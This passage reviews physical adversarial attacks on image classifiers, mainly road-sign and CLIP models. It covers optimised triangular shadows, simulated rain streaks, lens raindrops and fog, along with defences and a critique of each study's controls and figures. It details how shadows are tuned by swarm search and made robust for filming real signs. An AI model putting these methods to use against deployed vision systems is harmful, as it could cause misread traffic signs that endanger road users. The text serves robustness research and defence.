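where $w$, $c_1$ and $c_2$ are fixed weights and $r_1$ and $r_2$ are random numbers between 0 and 1. Take a single coordinate that stands at 10 and is moving at 2 per round, with a personal best of 14 and a swarm best of 20. If $w$ and the two products are all 0.5, the new velocity is 1 + 2 + 5 = 8, and the coordinate moves to 18. The method needs only the confidence at each position, so sudden jumps do no harm.

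The search stops as soon as the label changes. If it fails, it starts again from new random triangles, up to five runs in all.

### Results on two small sign classifiers

The targets were two small convolutional networks from earlier research on stickers. One recognises the 16 most common classes of US road sign in the LISA dataset, and the other the 43 classes of German sign in the GTSRB dataset. The table gives success rates in per cent and the average number of queries.

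| Shadow coefficient k | LISA success | LISA queries | GTSRB success | GTSRB queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 100.00 | 27 | 97.37 | 98 |
| 0.43 | 98.23 | 91 | 90.47 | 127 |
| 0.55 | 93.18 | 169 | 84.25 | 188 |
| 0.70 | 72.71 | 293 | 66.73 | 343 |

Even at 0.70, where a lightness of 70 falls only to 49, the attack fooled both networks on about two thirds of the signs or more. The table's query counts are averages over successful attacks only. Failed attacks use up all their runs, so the average over all attacks is higher, especially for faint shadows.

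The experiment has no control with random shadows, so its results don't separate the harm done by a shadow from the harm done by tuning it. A swarm uses one query per particle in every round, so an average of 27 queries allows very few rounds, and many of the first random triangles at k = 0.20 probably fooled the classifier without any search. Zhai and colleagues reported how often ordinary rain fooled their target, which makes that separation possible for rain.

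The rates also apply only to well-lit signs. Zhong and colleagues used the lightness limit of 120 out of 255 to remove every image that was very dark or already in shadow. This is reasonable for measuring the effect of an added shadow, but cars also encounter dark and shaded signs.

More complicated shadows worked better. Using a polygon with nine sides instead of three raised the attack's success rate from 97.95% to 99.59% on LISA and from 90.80% to 97.59% on GTSRB, where it removed about three quarters of the attack's failures. Zhong and colleagues kept to triangles because shapes with many sides look unnatural and are harder to produce with a real shadow. Running the search 100 times instead of 10 helped less, raising success on GTSRB from 91.76% to 93.22%.

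The attacker can't choose which wrong label the classifier gives. Zhong and colleagues attribute this to how little a shadow can vary, since it can only darken. In their outdoor and indoor trials, however, most frames of each video received the same wrong label.

Another simulation moved a shadow with the sun across eight German speed-limit signs from 8:25 to 8:35 a.m. The classifier misread all eight, but only for tens of seconds to several minutes. It read one "30" sign as 80 for two minutes and as 20 for the next 45 seconds, then read it correctly again. A shadow that fools the classifier in one position may therefore be harmless a short distance away.

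### Training on shadows and adding edge maps

Zhong and colleagues considered full adversarial training too slow because it would run the swarm search on every training image in every round. Instead, they added a shadow with random corners and a random k to each image, then attacked the retrained networks with a new search.

| Network | Accuracy on clean images (%) | Robust accuracy at k = 0.43 (%) | Average queries |
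|---|---|---|---|
| LISA, ordinary | 99.63 | 1.73 | 91 |
| LISA, random shadows | 99.56 | 40.93 | 850 |
| GTSRB, ordinary | 99.00 | 9.53 | 127 |
| GTSRB, random shadows | 98.91 | 25.57 | 465 |

Training on random triangular shadows barely reduced clean accuracy and made the attack require several times as much computation, but the attack still succeeded on 59% of the US signs and 74% of the German ones. A random triangle is rarely the worst one, so the networks probably saw few shadows like those the attack finds. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well training on worst-case shadows would work.

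In *Shadows Aren't So Dangerous After All*, Wang, Mayor and colleagues (2022) gave the network a fourth input channel in addition to red, green and blue. This channel is either an edge map, which marks sharp changes in brightness, or a threshold map, which makes a pixel white if it is brighter than a weighted average of its 3 × 3 neighbourhood and black otherwise.

The threshold map resists shadows because it records only whether each pixel is lighter than the average of its neighbourhood. Suppose a pixel has a lightness of 70 and its neighbourhood averages 60, so the pixel is white on the map. A shadow with a k of 0.43 reduces these values to 30.1 and 25.8, so the pixel stays white. The map changes mainly along the shadow's border, where the shadow covers only part of a pixel's neighbourhood.

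The table shows the robust accuracy, in per cent, that Wang and colleagues report for GTSRB. The second column comes from their own test of random-shadow training, which gave a slightly higher figure at k = 0.43 than Zhong and colleagues found.

| k | No defence | Random shadows only | Threshold map | Edge map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 2.63 | 15.89 | 73.82 | 75.41 |
| 0.43 | 9.53 | 28.38 | 76.63 | 78.02 |
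| 0.70 | 33.27 | 55.30 | 78.57 | 85.46 |

Accuracy on clean images stayed at about 98%. The gain is large, and it holds for very dark shadows, where random-shadow training does worst. The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from the maps in the fourth channel, because the defended networks also trained on random shadows and on sheared, rotated and shifted copies of the signs.

Wang and colleagues ran the attack code of Zhong and colleagues unchanged against the defended network. This is a fairer test than running an unchanged gradient attack, because the maps cause gradient masking, while the swarm search doesn't use gradients and can look for triangles that fool the network and its map together. Still, an attacker who knew about the map could adapt the attack by using polygons with more sides, which were already more effective on the undefended network, or by placing the shadow's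 border where a false edge resembles part of another sign. The 78% is therefore best read as an upper limit on robustness to shadows.

Their results don't show that the defence makes attacks slower. They report an average of 456 queries against the edge-map network at k = 0.43, compared with 126 against random-shadow training. But the figures in their row for random-shadow training almost all match those that Zhong and colleagues published for the undefended network. For the retrained network, Zhong and colleagues reported 465 queries, about the same as for the edge map.

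Wang and colleagues also argue that a shadow is a special case of an Lp-bounded change, because multiplying lightness by k can't alter it by more than 100 × |k − 1|, or 57 units at k = 0.43. This is correct, but the limit they derive from it for RGB values is not exact, because they treat the conversion from LAB as multiplication by a single matrix and the conversion isn't linear. They describe the defence as a starting point that isn't robust enough for critical tasks.

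### Repairing the image or outvoting it

Retraining doesn't help someone who can't change the classifier, so Cao, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Secure Traffic Sign Recognition*, repair the image before it reaches the classifier. Their system, SafeSign, combines several views of the same sign, taken as the car approaches, and fills in the parts that look contaminated. It is trained on signs that another network has marked with a wide range of artificial patches, so it doesn't require advance knowledge of the attack.

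Cao and colleagues report an average accuracy gain of 54.8% across three recognition models and four attacks, which used infrared light, lasers, shadows and a projector. An average over such different attacks doesn't show how well the system repairs shadows. Using several views also helps less against a shadow than against a reflection, because a shadow on a flat sign stays in the same place on it wherever the camera is.

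A repair network can also be attacked. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness of Image Shadow Removal with Shadow-adaptive Attacks* (2024) presents an attack on networks that remove shadows from photographs. According to the survey *Single-Image Shadow Removal Using Deep Learning* (2024), ordinary PGD noise is easy to see in the dark parts of a picture, so the attack sets each pixel's noise budget based on its brightness. This requires access to the image file, which someone who can only cast a shadow on a sign doesn't have.

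In *Time Traveling to Defend Against Adversarial Example Attacks in Image Classification*, Etim and Szefer (2024) proposed that a car use its location to fetch past Google Street View images of a sign, classify them along with the current view and take a majority vote.

They tested this on five US signs: stop, pedestrian crossing, yield, merge and turn right. For each sign, the swarm search found a shadow that fooled the LISA network, which had between 78% and 94% confidence in the wrong label. They then added three older images of each sign, some dating back to 2016, and the network classified all 15 correctly. The vote gave the right label for all five signs, while a network trained on random shadows got two right.

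The perfect score follows from the voting rule. With three correct old images and one current image, the vote is at least three to one whatever the attacker does, so the test measures how well the network classifies clean Street View pictures. The old images would also outvote the current one if the sign had really changed, for example to a new speed limit. Etim and Szefer acknowledge this and suggest a warning when the old and current labels disagree. They also note that the method fails for new signs and in places without Street View, and they assume that the attacker can't falsify the car's location.

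### Larger sign classifiers

The two networks in the 2022 experiments are far smaller than those now in common use. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and Pesé, August 2026) took shadow images made to fool the small networks and tested them on four larger ones: two convolutional networks (ResNet-18 and ResNet-34) and two vision transformers (Swin-T and ViT-B/16). The table gives accuracy on GTSRB in per cent.

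| Network | Clean images | Shadow images | Shadow images, language-guided training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 96.0 | 61.4 | 73.9 |
| ResNet-34 | 96.1 | 56.7 | 65.9 |
| Swin-T | 99.5 | 71.1 | 74.4 |
| ViT-B/16 | 99.0 | 68.1 | 76.3 |

Shadows chosen to fool a small network lowered the accuracy of the larger ones by 28 to 39 percentage points. The attacker never queried the larger networks, and choosing shadows to fool those networks directly would probably lower their accuracy further.

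The last column shows a defence called LAMDA, which uses no shadows in training. It adds a second task that trains the network to represent each sign much as a frozen language model encodes a written description of it, such as "red sign with white bar". A third task teaches the network which class names are similar in meaning. After training, the defender discards the language part, so the classifier runs as fast as before.

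MohajerAnsari and colleagues compared LAMDA with nine standard defences, most of which lowered accuracy on shadow images. A median filter lowered it by 6 to 13 points and JPEG compression by 1 to 12. Both remove fine detail that helps the classifier identify the sign, but leave the shadow, a broad dark triangle, in place. Histogram equalisation, which evens out brightness, made no difference to the ResNets but raised accuracy by 3.0 points on Swin-T and 4.5 on ViT-B/16.

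LAMDA was the only one of the ten methods to help all four networks, but part of its largest gain may have little to do with shadows. ResNet-18's accuracy rose by 12.5 points on shadow images, but it also rose by 4 points on clean images, where its baseline was below the small network's 99%. The shadow images were fixed in advance, so no attacker searched for triangular shadows that fool a LAMDA-trained network. The study also allowed training only on clean images, so it doesn't compare LAMDA with training on images with random shadows.

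### Four CLIP models

In *When Lighting Deceives*, Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025) tried the attack on CLIP models, which label a picture by its best-matching caption. They kept the setup of Zhong and colleagues except for the target model. They used 300 photographs of everyday things such as buses, dogs and pizzas, with 80 possible labels.

*A Semantic Decoupling–Based Two-Stage Rainy-Day Attack for Revealing Weather Robustness Deficiencies* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, January 2026) gives the same shadow figures for comparison with its rain attack. *Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, April 2026) repeats them alongside a new attack that uses coloured light. The three papers therefore contain only one set of shadow results. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

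| Model | Clean | Shadow | Random relighting | Optimised relighting | Triangle of coloured light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 | 97 | 84 | 71 | 46 | 29 |
| Meta-CLIP ViT-L/14 | 98 | 82 | 81 | 64 | 23 |
| EVA-CLIP ViT-G/14 | 98 | 95 | 93 | 84 | 36 |
| OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14 | 93 | 79 | 67 | 51 | 11 |

Shadows lowered these models' accuracy by 3 to 16 points, far less than they lowered the sign classifiers' accuracy. This doesn't prove that CLIP models handle shadows better, because the task was also different. A triangular shadow can cover the few strokes that distinguish a "30" sign from an "80", but it seldom makes a bus look like any of the other 79 classes. None of these studies tested the sign classifiers and the CLIP models on the same images.

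The shadows usually had an even smaller effect on models that write about images. Liu and colleagues asked several of these models questions about the shadow images made to fool OpenAI's CLIP. One version of BLIP-2 fell from 63% to 50% correct, but LLaVA-1.6 stayed at 64% and LLaVA-1.5 fell by only one percentage point.

The other columns suggest that the shadow's small effect here reflects a weak attack more than strong models. Liu and colleagues' own method relights the whole scene with three simulated lamps. Even with the lamps placed at random, it lowered all four models' accuracy more than the optimised shadow did, although the network that redraws the scene may have caused some of the errors.

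Zhao and colleagues' attack is closer to a shadow, since it also draws one triangle. But the triangle is half-transparent, can have any colour, and must fit inside a circle whose radius is a fifth of the picture's shorter side. In a square picture it can cover at most about 5% of the area, yet the attack cut the accuracy of OpenAI's CLIP to 11%. Colour probably explains part of the difference, and a longer search may explain some of the rest. Zhao and colleagues allowed about 10,000 trial images per photograph (200 rounds of 50 candidates), while the successful shadow searches on road signs needed a few hundred at most on average.

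## Experiments with simulated rain

Zhai and colleagues compared the streaks from their attack with ordinary simulated rain covering the same area, whereas Zhong and colleagues had no control with untuned shadows. Tuning the streaks mattered a great deal for the model under attack but much less for other models.

### Turning noise into streaks

To imitate the streak that a falling drop leaves in a photograph, Zhai and colleagues start with an image that is black except for a few bright points at random positions. They shift this image repeatedly in one direction by a small step and add up the copies. For a single drop, the streak $R$ and the rainy picture $X'$ are in essence

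$$R=\sum_{i=0}^{N} w_i\,T_{i\Delta}(n),\qquad X'=X+R$$

where $n$ is the bright point, $T_{i\Delta}$ moves it by $i$ steps of size $\Delta$, and $w_i$ is the weight of that copy. Take a point with a brightness of 0.8, on a scale from 0 to 1, and shift it down three times by one pixel. If all four copies have a weight of 0.3, the result is a line four pixels long that brightens each pixel by 0.24, or about 61 of 255 levels. Unequal weights make the streak fade towards one end.

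The attack runs for 20 rounds. Each round computes the gradient of the loss for the rainy picture and uses it to adjust the brightness of the points, the direction and length of the shift, and the weights. At the end, the attack keeps the picture with the highest loss. Three limits keep the rain plausible. By default, at most 0.5% of pixels can hold a bright point, or about 447 points in a picture of 299 × 299 pixels. The shift can't exceed 0.2, or about a tenth of the picture's width in the coordinates this kind of transformation normally uses. No weight can exceed 0.3.

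All the streaks share one direction, but each drop has its own set of weights. With ten shifts per streak, 447 drops would let the attacker choose about 4,900 weights, even without separate weights for each colour, whereas a triangular shadow is defined by only six numbers. The attacker can therefore brighten or dim individual streaks wherever this most disrupts classification, so the attack is closer to adding noise along thin lines than to choosing weather conditions.

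The attack on Inception v3 had a success rate of 98.6% with the default limits. Tightening one limit at a time reduced this only modestly, to 81.5% with a fifth as many drops, 85.4% with a maximum shift of 0.01, and 82.3% with a maximum weight of 0.05.

### Ordinary and optimised rain compared

The control used the 1,000 pictures from the 2017 NeurIPS competition. Zhai and colleagues tuned the rain on Inception v3 and then tested the same pictures on three other networks. The table gives the percentage of pictures that each network misclassified, including those it got wrong without rain.

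| Rain | Inception v3 (attacked) | Inception v4 | Inception-ResNet v2 | Xception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.1 | 2.9 | 0.2 | 4.0 |
| Light, ordinary | 39.3 | 38.5 | 36.4 | 38.8 |
| Light, optimised | 81.5 | 46.7 | 41.8 | 53.0 |
| Heavier, ordinary | 45.5 | 43.2 | 41.6 | 44.0 |
| Heavier, optimised | 98.6 | 54.3 | 50.1 | 62.5 |

Tuning the heavier rain raised the error rate by 53.1 percentage points on the attacked network, but by only 11.1 points on Inception v4, from 43.2% to 54.3%. Untuned rain had already added 40.3 points on Inception v4, so it caused most of the "attack success" there. The same is true of the other two networks.

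Zhai and colleagues matched the two kinds of rain by the area that the streaks cover but not by their brightness, and they took the ordinary rain from an older rendering method. Some of the difference could therefore come from how the two methods draw a streak. Untuned rain from their own generator would have been a closer control. The drawing method is unlikely to explain the 53-point gap on Inception v3, because the same pictures produced a far smaller gap on the other networks, but it could account for part of the smaller gaps.

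Better transfer methods helped the rain attack, as they help noise attacks. When the attacker also varied the input at random during the search, the optimised rain fooled Inception v4 on 76.4% of pictures, compared with 73.8% for noise made with the same method.

### Rain against ensemble-trained networks

Zhai and colleagues report their most striking result on a defended model, an Inception v3 network with ensemble adversarial training. Optimised rain had a success rate of 65.7% against it, compared with 15.9% for noise made with the same momentum method. The table gives their success rates in per cent, averaged over the three undefended networks to which the attacks transferred and over three ensemble-trained ones.

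| Attack made on Inception v3 | Undefended networks | Ensemble-trained networks |
|---|---|---|
| Noise, momentum method | 47.1 | 13.1 |
| Optimised rain, momentum method | 55.6 | 64.4 |
| Noise, best method for each group | 71.1 | 27.8 |
| Optimised rain, best method for each group | 73.4 | 67.4 |
| Ordinary rain | 42.9 | Not tested |

The rain and noise attacks were compared at different strengths. The noise attacks kept their default settings, which normally cap the change at 16 levels per pixel. The rain leaves most pixels unchanged, but a single copy of a bright point at the maximum weight adds between 54 and 77 levels, several times that cap.

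The missing figure in the last row, the ensemble-trained networks' error rate in ordinary rain, matters even more. Ordinary rain accounted for most of the errors on undefended networks, but its share here is unknown. If that error rate is 60%, tuning adds almost nothing, but if it is 20%, tuning causes most of the errors.

Ensemble training greatly reduced the success of transferred noise but gave no visible protection against these streaks. The defended networks even did worse in the rain than the undefended ones under the momentum method. This is understandable, since their training included only faint noise. None of these networks was trained with PGD.

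### Removing the rain before classification

Zhai and colleagues also used their rain for defence. A deraining network is trained on pairs of pictures with and without rain to restore the clean picture from the rainy one. For each training pair, they generated several optimised rain layers, blended them with random weights and added the blend to either the clean or the rainy picture. They did this with two existing networks, PreNet and EfDeRain, then measured how well the four classifiers did on the restored pictures.

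With Inception v3, accuracy was 95.9% on clean pictures and 54.5% in the heavier ordinary rain. The deraining network PreNet raised it to 82.4% with its normal training and to 85.6% when adversarial rain was added to that training. Normal training thus recovered 27.9 of the 41.4 lost points, and the adversarial rain recovered another 3.2. Across both deraining networks and all four classifiers, adversarial rain added between 2.4 and 3.5 points.

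Even this gain may not depend on the rain being adversarial. In a separate test of picture quality on a standard set of rainy images, Zhai and colleagues also trained PreNet on blends of several ordinary rain layers. Measured by the signal-to-noise ratio of the restored pictures, the blends gave more than half the improvement of the optimised layers for PreNet and about two fifths for EfDeRain. The classification test did not include blended ordinary rain.

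All the rainy pictures in the classification test had ordinary rain, so the results show that deraining helps a classifier in bad weather, but not that it stops the attack. An attacker who knows about the deraining network could also compute gradients through it to look for streaks that it fails to remove.

### AdvRD and the drops on the lens

A drop on the lens or a window stays in place rather than leaving a streak, and it bends the light from behind it, so part of the picture looks blurred or distorted. This effect is hard to describe with formulas, so *Adversarial Attack with Raindrops* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduces AdvRD, a method that trains a network to draw the drops instead.

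The method builds on the generative adversarial network, in which two networks train against each other. A generator takes a clean photograph and a list of 64 random numbers, $z$, and adds drops to the photograph. A discriminator is trained to distinguish the results from real photographs taken through wet glass. The training set had 1,119 pairs of pictures with and without real drops. Training also penalises the total change to the picture, which keeps the drops from spreading over all of it.

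A generator trained only in this way rarely fools a classifier, so Liu and colleagues added a third network, a ResNet-50 classifier, and a term that rewards misleading it:

$$L_{adv}=\left|\,L_C\big(G(x,z),y\big)-\eta\,\right|$$

Here $G(x,z)$ is the picture with drops, $y$ is its correct label and $L_C$ is the classifier's loss. The term is smallest when the loss equals the target $\eta$, so it doesn't train the generator to raise the loss any further. Liu and colleagues set $\eta$ to 2. With the usual loss for classifiers, a loss of 2 means that the ResNet-50 gives the correct label a probability of about 13.5%. Higher targets made the drops more damaging but, by a statistical measure, less like real ones.

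The generator stays fixed after training, and the attacker searches only for a $z$ that fools the target. An attacker with gradients starts from up to 25 random values and takes ten steps from each. An attacker without gradients draws 25 random values and keeps any that work. Both can use only drops that the generator can produce, which is a much stricter limit than the one on Zhai and colleagues' streaks.

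With gradients, AdvRD fooled four ordinary networks on 84.2% to 91.0% of the NeurIPS competition pictures. It also fooled a ResNet-50 on 88.1%. Liu and colleagues credit this network to the method of Mądry and colleagues, so it was presumably PGD-trained. Evidence on rain and PGD training is rare, and this result suggests that the training gave little or no protection against drops. But the comparison is rough, because noise limited to 16/255 fooled the same network on 86% to 92% of pictures, so the test was severe enough for other attacks to defeat it too. Liu and colleagues also don't give the network's error rate without an attack, and PGD-trained ImageNet networks usually misclassify many unaltered pictures.

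Without using gradients, AdvRD had an average success rate of 53.4% on three ordinary networks and 59.4% on three ensemble-trained ones. The best noise attack averaged 25.1% on the ensemble-trained networks. Liu and colleagues infer that conventional adversarial training may not work against raindrops. However, AdvRD could try 25 patterns on the target itself, while the noise was generated on Inception v3 and tried once on each target.

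Repeated attempts make an attack much more likely to succeed. If a random pattern had only a 3% chance of fooling a network, and the attempts were independent, at least one of 25 would succeed 53% of the time. Real attempts on the same picture are not independent, because some pictures are easier to spoil than others. Still, the experiment would need the success rate for a single random pattern to show how dangerous a typical set of drops is.

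Training on AdvRD drops made the networks considerably more resistant to the attack. Liu and colleagues added the drops to half of the training pictures in each pass, then attacked the retrained networks with AdvRD. The figures are in per cent.

| Network and data | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after | Attack success before | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet pictures | 76.1 | 73.4 | 64.5 | 29.0 |
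| ResNet-18, Chinese road signs | 98.1 | 99.7 | 72.6 | 18.2 |
| ResNet-18, German road signs | 97.5 | 99.0 | 66.6 | 23.5 |

The same generator produced the drops for training and testing, so these figures are a favourable case. They don't show how the networks would perform on drops generated by a different method. Liu and colleagues also tested the networks with real water.

### Searching for the best drop positions

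*AdvRain* (Guesmi, Hanif and Shafique, 2023) fixes the appearance of the drops and searches only for their positions. It builds each drop from a circle and an oval, blurs the picture inside it and adds a fish-eye distortion. Drops that run into each other merge. Zhai and colleagues also call their streak attack AdvRain, but the two methods have little in common.

The search begins with Grad-CAM, which uses a network's gradients to mark the parts of a picture that most influence its answer. The attacker tries random positions within those parts and keeps those that lower accuracy most. Guesmi and colleagues intend the pattern for a transparent sticker on the lens, which can't change from picture to picture, so one pattern has to work for all pictures of a class. The accuracy figures come from simulation.

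The paper states that 20 drops reduce the accuracy of VGG-19 on ImageNet by more than 45%, but its detailed results show a reduction of 41 or 63 percentage points, depending on the size of the drops. The table shows the remaining accuracy in per cent, starting from 100%. The share of the picture covered is a rough calculation for 224 × 224 pixels that treats each drop as a circle and ignores overlaps.

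| Drops | Radius in pixels | Share of picture covered | VGG-19, ImageNet | ResNet-34, Caltech-101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 13 | 59 | 69 |
| 10 | 15 | 14 | 57 | 70 |
| 40 | 10 | 25 | 39 | 43 |
| 20 | 15 | 28 | 37 | 55 |

VGG-19's accuracy closely tracks the area the drops cover, so the number of drops alone is a poor measure of the attack's strength. Ten large drops lower accuracy about as much as 20 small ones, and 20 large drops about as much as 40 small ones.

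The effect also depends on the class. With 20 small drops, VGG-19 recognised 82% of parrots but only 22% of Walker hounds. ImageNet has 120 dog breeds, many of them alike, so blurring a few details is enough to make the model mistake one breed for another. These errors are arguably less serious than the average suggests.

Guesmi and colleagues compared three arrangements of drops to show the value of the search. Accuracy was 97% with random positions, 76% with positions that the search had not yet optimised, and 40% with the final ones. If this is typical, placement matters far more for lens drops than tuning does for streaks on a network the attacker hasn't seen. But they tested only one example of each arrangement, and another random one might do more harm. Averaging over many random patterns would settle the question. Guesmi and colleagues also don't describe a separate set of pictures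 for the final test, so it is unclear how well a pattern works on pictures of the class that were not used in the search.

### fakeWeather and attacks without queries

All the attacks described so far learn something from a classifier. Marchisio, Caramia and colleagues (2022) tried to avoid this in *fakeWeather*. Their attacker knows only the image size and applies one fixed mask to every image, so the attack needs no gradients, substitute model or queries.

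The simulated rain is a mask made of a few pixel patterns, which are simplified from photographs taken through wet lenses. A cross of five pixels represents a cluster of drops, a pair of pixels represents a smaller patch, and a vertical line represents a trickle. All the patterns are opaque light grey. The crosses are concentrated in the bottom corners, where water tends to collect, and the other patterns are scattered above them.

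Marchisio and colleagues tested the rain mask on 200 CIFAR-10 pictures with three networks. LeNet-5 is a very small convolutional network, ResNet-32 is a deeper one, and CapsNet groups its units to keep better track of how an object's parts fit together. Their success rates count every misclassified picture, including those a network gets wrong without the mask. The last column of the table shows the success rate minus the error rate on clean pictures. That error rate was measured on the full test set, so it is only approximate for these 200.

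| Network | Error on clean pictures (%) | Error with the rain mask (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | 25.1 | 72 | 47 |
| ResNet-32 | 7.7 | 67 | 59 |
| CapsNet | 20.2 | 36 | 16 |

Marchisio and colleagues describe ResNet-32 as slightly more robust than LeNet-5 because it is deeper. After the subtraction, however, the mask did more harm to ResNet-32. CapsNet was the least affected under either count, although a similar mask for hail fooled it on 63% of pictures.

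The attack shows that an attacker may need to know very little, but it was tested under favourable conditions. A CIFAR-10 picture is only 32 pixels wide, so a cross three pixels wide spans nearly a tenth of its width, and hard-edged grey squares look little like water. Guesmi and colleagues later applied the method to ImageNet pictures and compared it with their own attack at equal structural similarity to the originals. The fixed mask succeeded on 37% of pictures and their attack on 65%. Part of that difference arises because their attack uses a search, which fakeWeather deliberately omits.

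### Rain and uneven light against CLIP models

In January 2026, Hu and colleagues combined rain with changes in lighting to attack models that connect pictures and language. They used the same 300 photographs and four CLIP models as in the shadow and relighting tests.

Their attack has two stages. In the first, a fixed layer of rain $R$ blends with the photograph $I$, and the attacker adjusts only the strength of the blend, $w$:

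$$I^{(1)}=(1-w)\,I+w\,R$$

The attacker tries to reduce the margin by which the correct caption outscores the best wrong one. To discourage heavy damage to the picture, the attack penalises changes to the features that another network extracts from it. In the second stage, $w$ stays fixed while the attacker tunes the rain's intensity, density, direction and blur and the length and width of its streaks, with drops at several scales. The attacker also places soft patches of lighting that brighten or darken parts of the scene. The search uses CMA-ES, an evolutionary method that repeatedly draws a group of candidate settings from a probability distribution, scores them and moves the distribution towards the best ones.

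The first stage changes only the picture, moving it closer to the point where the model changes its answer, though Hu and colleagues describe it as loosening the model's link between image and meaning. On its own, it fooled Meta-CLIP on at most 12.7% of pictures, while the full attack reached 57.7% in the same tests. These tests varied the first stage's settings but never left it out, so they don't show how much the second stage depends on it.

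The table gives accuracy in per cent, then the number of percentage points lost under the full attack and under two reduced versions.

| Model | Clean | Full attack | Points lost, full attack | Points lost, no lighting | Points lost, no multi-scale drops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 | 97 | 35 | 62 | 36 | 12 |
| Meta-CLIP ViT-L/14 | 98 | 42 | 56 | 45 | 17 |
| EVA-CLIP ViT-G/14 | 98 | 58 | 40 | 31 | 13 |
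| OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14 | 93 | 54 | 39 | 27 | 20 |

The drops account for most of the attack's effect, but the lighting adds 9 to 26 points. The full figures therefore include the effects of both the rain and lighting chosen to mislead the classifiers. The attack was stronger than optimised relighting on three of the models but slightly weaker on OpenAI's CLIP.

Hu and colleagues didn't test ordinary rain. This omission is serious because the blend can reach a strength of 0.7, which leaves only 30% of the photograph's original contrast. A difference of 100 brightness levels between an animal and the grass behind it would shrink to 30. The penalties discourage such strong blends but don't rule them out, and Hu and colleagues don't report how strong the blends were. Given Zhai and colleagues' result, we can't safely assume that tuning caused most of the errors.

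Hu and colleagues then gave the rainy pictures to six models that answer questions about images, without further tuning, and used GPT-4o to judge the answers. LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP each fell from 68% to 38% correct, and OpenFlamingo fell from 45% to 14%. Shadows had barely affected some of these models. However, the models use the same CLIP image encoders that the attack targeted, so the result is stronger evidence that the attack transfers between tasks than that it transfers to unfamiliar models. All six came out by 2024, and the figures may not hold for current systems.

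### FogFool and aerial photographs

Fog lacks the sharp edges of rain streaks and drops. Zhuang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Physically-Induced Atmospheric Adversarial Perturbations*, used it to attack networks that classify satellite and aerial photographs. Their method, FogFool, starts by adding together six layers of Perlin noise, a type of smooth random pattern used in computer graphics. Each layer has twice the frequency and half the strength of the one before, so the first and broadest layer holds about three quarters of the energy if the layers are otherwise alike. The attack then uses the classifier's gradients to reshape the fog, smooths it and blends it with the photograph.

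Zhuang and colleagues report that the fog produced a wrong label of the attacker's choice on 97.67% of pictures in one collection and 99.93% in another. Up to 83.74% of pictures also fooled a network the attacker had no access to. The fog withstood JPEG compression and filtering better than rival attacks did, as one would expect of a pattern made mostly of low frequencies.

The 83.74% transfer rate should be compared with the error rate under untuned fog of the same density, a comparison like the one Zhai and colleagues made for rain. Pale fog lowers the contrast of the whole photograph whether or not anyone has tuned its shape, and classifiers already do worse in ordinary fog. Without this comparison, it is unclear how much of the 83.74% comes from the attack.

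## Tests with real shadows and real water

In the simulated attacks, the classifier received the shadows and rain exactly as the attacker drew them. A camera must first capture real shadows and water, and this can weaken or distort the pattern.

### How a camera changes the pattern

Distance weakens fine patterns the most. Suppose a perturbation alternately brightens and darkens neighbouring points on a sign by 8 levels. From twice as far away, each camera pixel covers two of these points and averages them, so the pattern disappears. A shadow darkens both points, so their average is just as dark. Zhong and colleagues consider pixel noise impractical on real signs because cameras can't capture it from far away. However, they note that in 2016 printed adversarial pictures still fooled a classifier when photographed with a phone.

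Distance weakens a shadow less, but a new viewing angle changes the triangle's shape in the image, overexposure can wash out the contrast between light and shade, and motion blur softens the edges.

Expectation over transformation, a method that Athalye and colleagues introduced in 2018, prepares an attack for such changes by optimising its average result over many simulated views. For a shadow with corners $\mathcal{V}$, Zhong and colleagues search for

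$$\min_{\mathcal{V}}\;\mathbb{E}_{t\sim\mathcal{T}}\left[f_{true}\big(t(x_{adv})\big)\right]$$

Here $x_{adv}$ is the sign with the shadow, $f_{true}$ is the classifier's confidence in the correct label, and $t$ is a random combination of changes. These changes can lower the resolution, adjust the brightness, shift the perspective, add motion blur and vary the shadow coefficient $k$. Zhong and colleagues approximate the average with the original image and ten altered copies.

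Suppose one triangle lowers the confidence to 0.05 in the original image but only to 0.80 in each of the ten copies, while another lowers it to 0.30 in all eleven images. An ordinary attack would choose the first triangle because it uses only the original image. Expectation over transformation averages the confidence over all eleven images, so it would choose the second triangle, whose average is 0.30 compared with 0.73 for the first.

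A low average doesn't guarantee success in every view. A triangle with a confidence of 0 in nine views and 0.90 in two averages 0.16, which is lower than the other two triangles' averages, but the classifier would still read the sign correctly in those two views. The method also prepares an attack only for the changes it simulates. *Adversarial Universal Stickers* (2025) cites earlier work with stickers on real signs as evidence that synthetic changes don't fully capture real conditions.

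A car that captures a sign in many frames could also classify it by majority vote. Zhong and colleagues therefore run a second search to maximise the average confidence in the wrong label that the first search produced. If most frames receive that same wrong label, the majority vote will also be wrong.

### Shadows on real signs

Zhong and colleagues cast the resulting shadows on real US speed-limit signs and filmed them with a camera moving towards each sign. They blocked sunlight with cardboard outdoors and used a flashlight in a dark stairwell indoors. The table gives the results for all five videos.

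| Place | True sign | Most common wrong label | Frames | Frames misread (%) | Frames with that wrong label (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outdoors | 25 | 35 | 220 | 100 | 95.91 |
| Indoors | 25 | 35 | 100 | 100 | 88 |
| Indoors | 30 | 35 | 100 | 100 | 93 |
| Indoors | 35 | 30 | 100 | 95 | 71 |
| Indoors | 45 | Signal ahead | 100 | 100 | 76 |

The shadows clearly still worked when filmed, and a majority vote across frames would have given the wrong answer in every video. But the 620 frames amount to only five independent trials, because neighbouring frames of a video are nearly identical. An attack that works on only 55% of signs would succeed in all five trials about 5% of the time.

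The test was also easier than an attack on a car would be. The target was the small LISA network, and in the outdoor frames the researchers drew a box around the sign by hand before the network classified it. A car has to find the sign itself, and its detector might crop the sign differently or miss it. As in their digital experiments, Zhong and colleagues give no error rate for randomly placed shadows. They also give none for the same signs filmed without a shadow.

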